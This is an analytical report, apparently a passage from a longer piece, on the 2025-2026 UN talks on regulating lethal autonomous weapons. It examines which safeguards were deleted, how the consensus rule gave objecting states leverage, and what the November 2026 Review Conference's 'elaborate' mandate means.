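| Ethical considerations | None on record | None on record | None on record |

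Ten of the convention's 128 parties defended the predictability clause, nearly as many wanted to change it, and two asked to delete it. Spain called its terms cornerstones of compliance with international humanitarian law. Ukraine's delegate said the clause reflected "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of Wednesday afternoon, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately". The United Kingdom also preferred to refer only to explainability, not traceability, because it thought the two ideas overlapped. Brazil and China were next on the speakers' list when the chair closed the discussion on Thursday, so neither gave its view of the clause then.

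The public record therefore shows that most of the governments that discussed this safeguard wanted to keep some version of it, but not that most states supported it. There is even less evidence of support for the words on ethics.

An observer from Utrecht University had suggested a fallback on Wednesday. She argued that other paragraphs already covered most of the disputed clause. For example, the prohibition of weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate in effect required predictability. Only traceability lacked a good substitute, so she proposed a sentence asking states to keep records such as operational logs. The group could then have deleted the clause and lost little. But this depended on the other paragraphs staying in the text, and the prohibition was removed.

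### What governments said they had lost

At the preparatory committee, several governments listed what was missing from the adopted report. Their accounts are better evidence than those of anonymous sources, because they had taken part in the talks and spoke in front of the other participants. Ireland regretted the loss of predictability, reliability, traceability, ethical perspectives and reviews of modified weapons. Cuba and Panama also mentioned ethics, and Mexico wanted stronger provisions on testing and bias. Brazil said the report no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons with effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC confirmed that the group had not kept a prohibition of unpredictable weapons. Brazil also said that all the earlier versions had included reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December text had none of them.

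Norway's delegate said the report did not include the requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. France also listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. Türkiye had still been referring to the measure shortly before the final closed session, so the group must have deleted or weakened it that night.

None of these governments mentioned a human check on targets identified by AI, which The Washington Post reported as one of the main deletions. Panama came closest, regretting the absence of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. This is further reason to think the Post was describing a more general provision. The governments also didn't say which country had demanded any particular deletion.

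In den Bosch defended the result to the committee, calling it "monumental" and a shared compromise that did not reflect any single delegation's preferred outcome. He saw the concessions as part of a process that would continue after the report, rather than as a loss. Germany's delegate, looking at the text "after a few nights rest", called it an excellent result given how many ways the talks could have failed.

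The governments seeking deletions also appear to have made concessions. Türkiye accepted "must" in at least six paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews, where the United States had asked to delete the word. The United States accepted the word "control", and Russia accepted a substantive text on weapons that it thought needed no new rules.

Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Panama and Switzerland all complained that the text lacked safeguards or other substantive elements. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and China did not complain that it had become too weak, though the United States named subjects that needed more work. Every delegation may have made concessions, as the chair said, but most of the safeguards removed from the text were ones that supporters of a treaty had wanted to keep.

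## How the consensus rule shaped the outcome

Under the consensus rule, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and the other governments that regretted the loss of safeguards had the same power to block the report as Russia and the United States, but none of them refused the text without the predictability clause. A veto gives the most leverage to governments that can accept having no agreement.

### Where the rule comes from

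Article 8 of the convention requires the parties to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", but does not mention consensus. Governments adopted the convention itself in 1980 without a vote. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, explains that they avoided a vote because they could not agree on how to hold one.

The rules of procedure also leave the question open. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain only one rule on making decisions, Rule 34, which just refers back to Article 8. The parties have relied on custom instead. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), the president of the Second Review Conference stated that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had taken no decisions by vote. That statement described past practice but did not oblige anyone to continue it.

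Rosert reports that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that the failure to choose a voting method in 1980 had not created a rule, and that the parties were free to choose another method. A Review Conference could therefore probably switch to majority voting, but it is unclear how it would decide to do so. Rosert relies on the rule that a majority of the participating states makes a quorum, but a quorum is how many states must be present, not how many must agree. If the parties need consensus to abandon consensus, one objector can keep the rule in place.

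In theory, a president could get round the need for consensus by ruling that a majority was enough. Under Rule 20, a president's ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. If overruling it also took consensus, the objectors could not reverse it, but they could still leave the convention. Tim Caughley, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, made a more modest proposal on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011). He accepted that a new protocol needs consensus, but argued that lesser decisions, such as which of two drafts to work from, should not require it.

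The expert group had less freedom than a Review Conference. Its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was to formulate the elements "by consensus". The UN's published terms for what appears to be the group's 2023 session also required it to adopt its report by consensus. The group therefore could not lawfully have voted in September unless the convention's parties had first changed its mandate.

### What counts as an objection

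In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman write that asking for a vote counts as a formal objection, but giving a critical speech or staying silent does not. If Austria had called for a vote to save the predictability clause, it would have broken the consensus itself.

A chair cannot treat a large majority as consensus. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for it amounted to consensus, but the president ruled that it did not. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

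States can also let a text pass and dissociate themselves from some or all of it. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security, partly because they mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from a whole framework on ammunition in 2023. So under the consensus rule, the United States and Russia could have opposed the safeguards without blocking the September report, by leaving the sentences in and recording their disagreement, much as Türkiye recorded its understandings.

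Deleting a sentence protected objecting states better than dissociating from the text, because nobody can cite a deleted sentence as agreed. Diplomats often reuse wording from a consensus text in later talks without negotiating it again. Ebo and Prizeman note that diplomats are less likely to do this if a state has dissociated itself from the text, but may still try.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an invented illustration. A majority and one objector are negotiating, and each side values the possible results like this:

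| Result | Value to the majority | Value to the objector |
|---|---|---|
| Strong text | 10 | −5 |
| Weak text | 4 | 2 |
| No text | 0 | 0 |

If the chair proposes the strong text, the objector blocks it because it prefers no text at all. The chair then proposes the weak text, which passes because both sides prefer it to nothing. The majority would much rather have the strong text, but it can only choose between the weak text, worth 4 to it, and no text, worth 0.

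Real negotiators have more than two texts to choose from. If there is also a middle text, worth 6 to the majority and 1 to the objector, both sides prefer it to failure. But the objector would rather have the weak text, and each side can threaten to refuse what the other wants.

If the majority gives in, it gets 4. If it holds out, it gets 6 if the objector yields and 0 if the talks collapse, so holding out is the better choice only if the objector is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If the objector gives in, it gets 1. If it holds out, it gets 2 if the majority yields and 0 if the talks collapse. Because it has less to lose, it needs only a better than even chance that the majority will yield.

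A deadline weakens the majority further. If the talks were due to resume next year, and that prospect were worth 3 to the majority, a collapse today would leave it with 3 instead of 0, and it should hold out if the objector were more than one-third likely to yield. On the last day of the last session, that threshold returns to two-thirds. A deadline also puts pressure on an objector that wants some agreement, but a government satisfied with existing law loses little when time runs out.

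Suppose the majority could negotiate a treaty worth 5 to it elsewhere, without the objector. It should then refuse the weak text, which is worth 4. If the strong and weak texts are the only ones available, the talks fail and the majority leaves. If the middle text is available, the majority can insist on it, and the objector should accept because a text worth 1 to it is better than nothing. An outside treaty can improve the text inside the talks even if nobody ever negotiates it, as long as the objector believes the majority would.

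Caughley argued that the possibility of a vote "concentrates the minds of negotiators" and raises the level at which they compromise, whether or not they vote.

### The bargaining in September

By 4 September the expert group had no meetings left, its mandate was about to expire, and the Review Conference was ten weeks away. Switzerland, Norway and the others that had warned against weakening the text gave way that night. The example predicts that governments will give way if they expect to get nothing by refusing.

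Without agreement, supporters would still have had limited options. In October 2025, Mei Ching Liu of the Singapore institute RSIS wrote that the group could include the elements in its report and note that not everyone accepted them. But the report also needed consensus, so an objector could have blocked that too. Alternatively, a delegation could submit the elements to the Review Conference as its own working paper, though Liu doubted that the conference would adopt it. That would have kept the predictability clause intact, but the draft would have had no more standing than any other proposal.

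Russia also had a reason to accept some text. It has repeatedly called the convention the best forum for autonomous weapons and opposed moving the subject to places where a majority can decide. A collapse of the talks would have strengthened the case for moving it. This may help explain why the word "control" and several uses of "must" survived. The United States also wanted the talks to continue.

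The majority might therefore have saved more of the draft by threatening to leave, but the threat would not have been very convincing because no government had opened treaty negotiations elsewhere. The majority also had an option that the example leaves out: it could accept the weak report in September and still start an outside process later.

Large legal teams and fast edits gave the objectors more leverage because silence counts as consent. If a small delegation cannot keep up and says nothing, a deletion goes through. Opposing a deletion is risky, since the report might fail over a phrase and other delegations might blame the one that spoke up. The GGE on LAWS rolling text also included a proviso that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, which let governments reopen old compromises on the last night.

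The Review Conference rules partly protect delegations against surprise. Rule 30 normally requires delegations to have a proposal in their working languages by the previous day, but it lets the president allow amendments that delegations receive the same day or never receive in writing. If the expert group had applied the normal rule strictly, it could not have considered any new wording on Friday night, including compromises that might have saved a safeguard.

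Consensus also makes it harder to tell how many governments wanted a change. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, which makes the opposition look more isolated than it is. Israel had publicly asked for several of the same deletions as the United States and Russia. If those two pressed hard enough in the closed talks, Israel could get those deletions without speaking.

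### Earlier talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2018 the convention's parties had to decide on the expert group's work for 2019. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support treaty negotiations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018). None of the 88 countries present objected to more talks, but Russia alone got them cut from ten days to seven. The meeting ended at 11.55 p.m. on its last day. The majority had little reason to refuse the shorter schedule, since seven days of talks were better than none.

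The Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 is an even closer parallel. Acheson reports in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* that on the final day, Russia's delegation kept repeating "our position has not changed", and the parties removed one piece of progress after another, including a reference to the harm that cluster munitions cause and a plan for three days of talks on anti-vehicle and similar mines. Human Rights Watch (2021) likewise concluded that consensus had let a few countries prevent progress on autonomous and incendiary weapons.

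The conference agreed only to keep talking about autonomous weapons, without a clear objective. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that a US representative called the result "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, urged the sixty or so countries that wanted a ban to start a parallel process that did not require consensus, but five years later they were still negotiating in the convention. One obstacle was that somebody had to host and pay for such a process, which the roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey thought might cost millions of dollars.

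An objector can also use up the time available before a deadline. In November 2023, Russia blocked the rules of procedure for more than a day of the three-day meeting that gave the expert group its mandate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. A year later, Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Acheson (2022) had already warned in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that the convention was becoming a "one-state forum".

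That phrase fits Russia's procedural tactics better than the dispute over a treaty, in which several governments have held the same position. The consensus rule has also frustrated the United States. In 2001, the United States and Denmark proposed a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which failed because China and a few others had doubts, according to the Arms Control Association. In May 2023, the United States and six allies offered the expert group draft articles on autonomous weapons, but the group settled for non-binding conclusions instead, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023).

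### When governments refused a weak text

The 2018 and 2021 talks fit the bargaining account, but they are not a strict test of it, because a weak result could have other causes. A stricter test is whether supporters of strong rules behave differently when they have a good alternative, as they did in 2011.

That year the Fourth Review Conference considered a protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2008, more than a hundred governments had adopted a separate treaty banning these weapons. The draft protocol was much weaker. Caughley wrote beforehand that it would largely be limited to munitions more than 30 years old and "of questionable military value". Its defenders, including the United States, argued that it would cover big producers and users that were not ready for a full ban.

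The conference ended without a protocol after about fifty states declared the draft unacceptable. Most of these governments wanted stronger rules, and they used the veto that opponents of strong rules usually rely on. They already had their outside treaty, so they lost little when the talks failed. Many probably thought the draft was worse than nothing, because it would have given legal cover to weapons they were trying to stigmatise. Supporters of the autonomous weapons text had no such treaty in September 2026.

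Governments had created that alternative by negotiating outside the convention, as they had for landmines ten years earlier. At the First Review Conference in 1995, consensus on stricter landmine rules broke down as states sought loopholes for technologies they produced or owned in large numbers, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995). The parties agreed on tighter restrictions in 1996, but not a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, and they completed a treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The Oslo conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus could not be reached.

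Norway led the similar process on cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. The rules that UNODA published for the first meeting of the resulting treaty's members allowed them to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. By January 2021 the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the cluster munitions treaty had 110, by Rosert's count. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

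Both treaties came from conferences that like-minded governments organised outside the UN. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came from a conference that the General Assembly had set up, and passed by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state took part.

### Thirty years without a new weapons law?

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) says the Guardian reported after the November Review Conference that the convention had not passed any new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. Taken literally, this is wrong, because in 2003 the parties adopted Protocol V, a binding agreement on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. It came into force in 2006 and had 96 parties by early 2021. The parties had also agreed in 2001 to extend the convention to civil wars.

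The claim is correct in a narrower sense. Protocol V is mainly about cleaning up after a war and does not forbid any weapon. Rosert calls it fairly weak because it makes the affected country responsible for clearance, rather than the army that fired the shells. The parties last restricted the use of a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines, a year after banning blinding lasers.

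Consensus can therefore produce binding law, at least when the states that could block it have to give up little. Protocol V let them keep all their weapons. The laser ban prohibited blinding lasers, but armies did not yet depend on them. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several of the governments that would have to agree are already building or using them.

### The case for consensus and the replies

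The main defence of consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with making a wide range of states willing to take part, including some that doubt the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. Rosert wants to replace the rule but accepts much of this defence. Governments are more likely to obey rules they have agreed to, and opponents may slowly change their positions after years of hearing the same arguments, which they would not hear if supporters of a ban met on their own.

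A treaty without the major powers might also bind few of the countries that matter most. Robert Trager, an international relations scholar who attended the 2021 talks, told Kahn that a country will not give up autonomous weapons if it fears that an adversary will acquire them. He also doubted that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties were good models. Governments knew what they were giving up in those treaties because they knew what the weapons could do, which was not yet true of autonomous weapons in 2021.

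Supporters of outside treaties reply that stigma can change the behaviour of countries that never join. Kahn gives the example of landmines. Many manufacturers stopped making them after the 1997 treaty, and in 2014 the United States, which had not signed, promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. This is evidence of influence, but stigma seems to work best on governments that do not expect to need the weapon soon. The Trump administration cancelled the American promise in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

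Another weakness in the defence of consensus is that Russia does not need a veto to avoid being bound by a protocol, because it could let one pass and then decline to join. Consensus gives the major powers control over the wording without committing them to follow it. Governments worked hard to remove non-binding sentences in September, which suggests that they expected the words to affect them anyway and supports the argument about stigma.

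Rosert proposes keeping consensus as the goal but letting two-thirds of the convention's parties decide by vote when it fails. That would be 86 of the 128 parties, more than the 70 that had called for negotiations on the group's text by September. Her rule would therefore not have guaranteed a treaty mandate, but it would have stopped any single government from blocking one. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states might require consensus only for commitments they would have to carry out at home, and set a lower threshold for political declarations. The expert group's report was not binding, so it would probably have fallen under the lower threshold.

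A 2018 UN conference on small arms shows how voting might have changed the outcome. Two states objected to paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. The conference's rules allowed votes, so delegates voted on those paragraphs separately and kept them. They then approved the whole document by 98 votes to none, with neither objecting state voting against it.

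## What the November 2026 Review Conference showed

After the September talks, Human Rights Watch thought the weakened report had still "left the door open" for more concrete action in November. Supporters of a treaty hoped to open negotiations at the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Instead, the conference gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

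### The EU's right to speak

The trouble began the week before, at the annual meetings of the parties to the convention's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia refused to accept the agenda or the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted when observers could speak. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

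The conditions covered every observer, including the ICRC and campaign groups, but Russia's target was the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers confined to a single segment at the end of the day, speaking "in a non-politicised manner". If any party reported a breach, the whole segment had to stop. If the EU had spoken first and mentioned Ukraine, Russia could have ended the segment before the ICRC spoke about weapons.

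Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that it would let one delegation take over the powers of the conference's president. The United States also objected to the conditions, even though they gave Russia a way to stall talks on a treaty that both governments opposed. This is relevant to September because some retellings of the Post's story had the two governments working together.

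Negotiators worked on the dispute over the weekend without settling it. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda and the talks went off camera, according to Løvold. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also attributes the disruption to the dispute over observers. The disruption did not last all week, and by Tuesday Pakistan was telling the other parties that they faced "one defining decision".

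Russia had used the same tactic at the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings. In 2024 it wanted each non-governmental organisation to speak only once, informally, and only after the parties had finished all their substantive business, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes how the parties ended up negotiating the 2023 outcome entirely behind closed doors.

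The chair had chosen to close the September talks, but the November talks left public view because of a procedural objection, so Russia did not have to ask for the cameras to be turned off.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, with a 2028 deadline. A clear majority backed the idea early in the week, and a dozen states supported a rival plan to finish within one year. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the opening day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the United States and Russia looked set to resist.

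Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, wrote the fullest account of what followed. The later drafts were shown on a screen in a closed meeting, so he probably relied on people in the room, and he says several of his claims about Russia are second-hand. The table follows his account.

| When | Proposed wording | Reported objections |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Russia and the US opposed binding rules |
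| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | The US and Russia, without details of who proposed what |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | Russia, reportedly to negotiations of any kind |
| Friday night | "Protocol", then two versions of an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | No specific objection, but supporters were trying to win over Russia and the US |
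| Saturday, about 02:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 03:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | None that prevented agreement |

Thursday's alternatives were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they have not agreed on. One alternative would have made the expert group start over. The group's 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025), and it had finished that work in September.

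Governments also argued about what the rules should do. By Thursday evening, the draft suggested that the rules would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Codifying would mean, for example, restating that an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, but this would probably count as a new rule, and its supporters would first have to persuade everyone that it was necessary. The draft's wording resembles the American view in September that the text should explain how to obey existing law, but Løvold does not say who proposed the wording.

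The "framework protocol" puzzled people, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. The term may have meant general principles first and details later. Later versions weakened the commitment to binding rules in stages. One described an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", so a government that wanted a purely voluntary text would have had to argue against the default. The next version dropped the presumption but still said that some of the instrument would be binding, and that commitment was also gone by two in the morning.

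Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The convention's full title already contains a similar phrase, "Prohibitions or Restrictions", but the objection was consistent with Russia's request in September to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used".

Løvold also reports corridor rumours that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a two-level game, in which a negotiator uses limits set at home as leverage abroad. The other side usually cannot tell whether a diplomat who says his capital forbids a word is reporting a fact or bargaining. If the Russian head of delegation did lack those instructions, the supporters' concessions on Friday night could not have saved "negotiate", however far they went.

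### How well the account holds up

News agencies confirm the beginning and end of this sequence better than the middle. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from Friday evening, quotes a draft in which states are asked to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Løvold's description of Friday afternoon's text includes part of the same phrase.

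The two accounts differ on whether the text was binding. Reuters said negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, while Løvold's "framework protocol" would have bound the states that accepted it. Reuters may have seen another version, or judged that a draft with so many qualifications would not lead to binding rules soon.

Several sources report the result. The Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), also reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry's press release describes a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. The ministry had good reason to present the result well, because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference, but it did not claim that the parties had agreed to negotiate a treaty. Løvold is the only source for the exact order of the drafts between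 Friday evening and 03:30.

### Russia's part and America's

Reporters divided the blame differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named only Russia in its headline. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduced a Swissinfo passage that singled out the United States among the opponents. Løvold blamed both the United States and Russia in his headline, but in his opening sentence he attributed the failure to Russia's refusal to accept one word.

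Most of this disagreement disappears if one distinguishes opposing a treaty from being the last country to object. The United States did oppose a treaty. Reuters listed it with Russia and Israel as against binding rules, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that it favoured voluntary norms. But the accounts of the final night describe only Russia objecting to specific wording.

It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 02:00 text. That version left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, which a government that preferred voluntary norms could accept, and in September the United States had agreed to the word "control" after resisting it. But it had no need to object while Russia was objecting, so its silence at that hour, if it was silent, would not show whether it accepted the text.

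The United States and Russia therefore held the same positions in both months, but their visible roles changed. Before the closed talks in September, the American delegate asked to delete the predictability clause, while Russia offered to help define its terms. In November, Russia did most of the visible blocking. These accounts of the final bargaining don't mention India and Türkiye, which had pressed for some of the September changes.

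The November reports also make one part of the Post's story more believable. Reuters saw Russia repeatedly take the floor on Friday to object and propose minor amendments, and saw Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the deadline approached. The Post had described the September night similarly, as many small edits made under time pressure. Løvold also makes this comparison, but he borrows the Post's phrase about paper cuts, so he adds little independent evidence about September. Russia's actions in November cannot establish who removed the words on ethics two months earlier.

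### What the parties agreed

The expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", in the operative words quoted by Løvold. According to Jurist, the group will do this in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide only after that. Jurist identifies the text the parties approved as the draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1.

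The September report also included a request for the conference to endorse its elements. Løvold, Jurist and the Associated Press do not mention an endorsement, so it remains unconfirmed. Endorsed elements would be the obvious first draft when the expert group meets again. Without an endorsement, the next chair could more easily start from the July draft or another earlier version.

The Swiss ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be seen less favorably. The earlier mandates give the favorable view some support. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself.

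The verb "elaborate" is a poor guide to how far this mandate goes. It was already in the 2021 mandate, which led to no treaty. But in 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments completed that treaty in 2024. Unlike the expert group, that committee knew from the start what kind of document it was writing.

Campaigners such as Løvold point out that Russia and the United States each kept the power to block any later move towards binding rules. They would also have kept it under the seven states' proposal, because the parties adopt protocols by consensus. But keeping the words "negotiate" and "protocol" out of the mandate lets them block binding rules without breaking a commitment. If a government had agreed in 2026 to negotiate a protocol, blocking it in 2028 would mean going back on that aim. Under the new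 mandate, it can help finish the text, insist that the text stay voluntary, and truthfully say it has done what it promised.

The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators insisted the result was better than nothing and that it showed UN disarmament could still function. The mandate names a product and a date, so "empty" is too strong, but campaigners have reason to distrust such mandates. Stop Killer Robots said the 2021 mandate fell "shockingly short" of what was needed, and although the expert group later produced two substantive reports, the parties were no closer to agreeing on a treaty.

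### Whether the September concessions paid off

Supporters of a treaty gave up safeguards in September but did not get negotiations in November. There is no sign that anyone had promised them negotiations, and Türkiye and Russia had openly opposed binding rules all along.

It is plausible, though impossible to test, that the concessions still led to the smaller gain. If the September talks had collapsed, the group would have arrived in November with its old task unfinished, and it would have been natural for the conference to ask it to "consider and formulate" again. Because the group had agreed on a list of elements, supporters could argue that the next step was to write the instrument.

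Supporters bargained in much the same way both times. On Friday, with the talks about to run over, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer told Reuters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands" and that no deal would be terrible for the world. He may have meant to pressure Russia, but a government that says this in public also tells its opponents that it will probably accept a weaker text. Over the next few hours, the majority accepted several weaker versions.

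### Calls to go elsewhere

Some supporters had given up on the convention before the conference opened. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like those that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Løvold reports that she would have been "very surprised" if Russia and the United States had accepted legal restrictions in Geneva. By Friday other civil society groups were also calling for a new process.

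In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He seems to have meant the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote can start negotiations.

These appeals came from campaigners and a humanitarian organisation. None of the governments quoted in the news reports of 20 to 23 November announced a separate process. In September, ministers at a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments were still calling for negotiations within the convention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and he leaves office at the end of the year.

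The new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028, but it does not forbid them to negotiate elsewhere before then. A group of states could open treaty talks in 2027 and keep attending the expert group, but they would have to staff two sets of meetings on the same subject. This would be hardest for the small delegations that had struggled to keep up with one.
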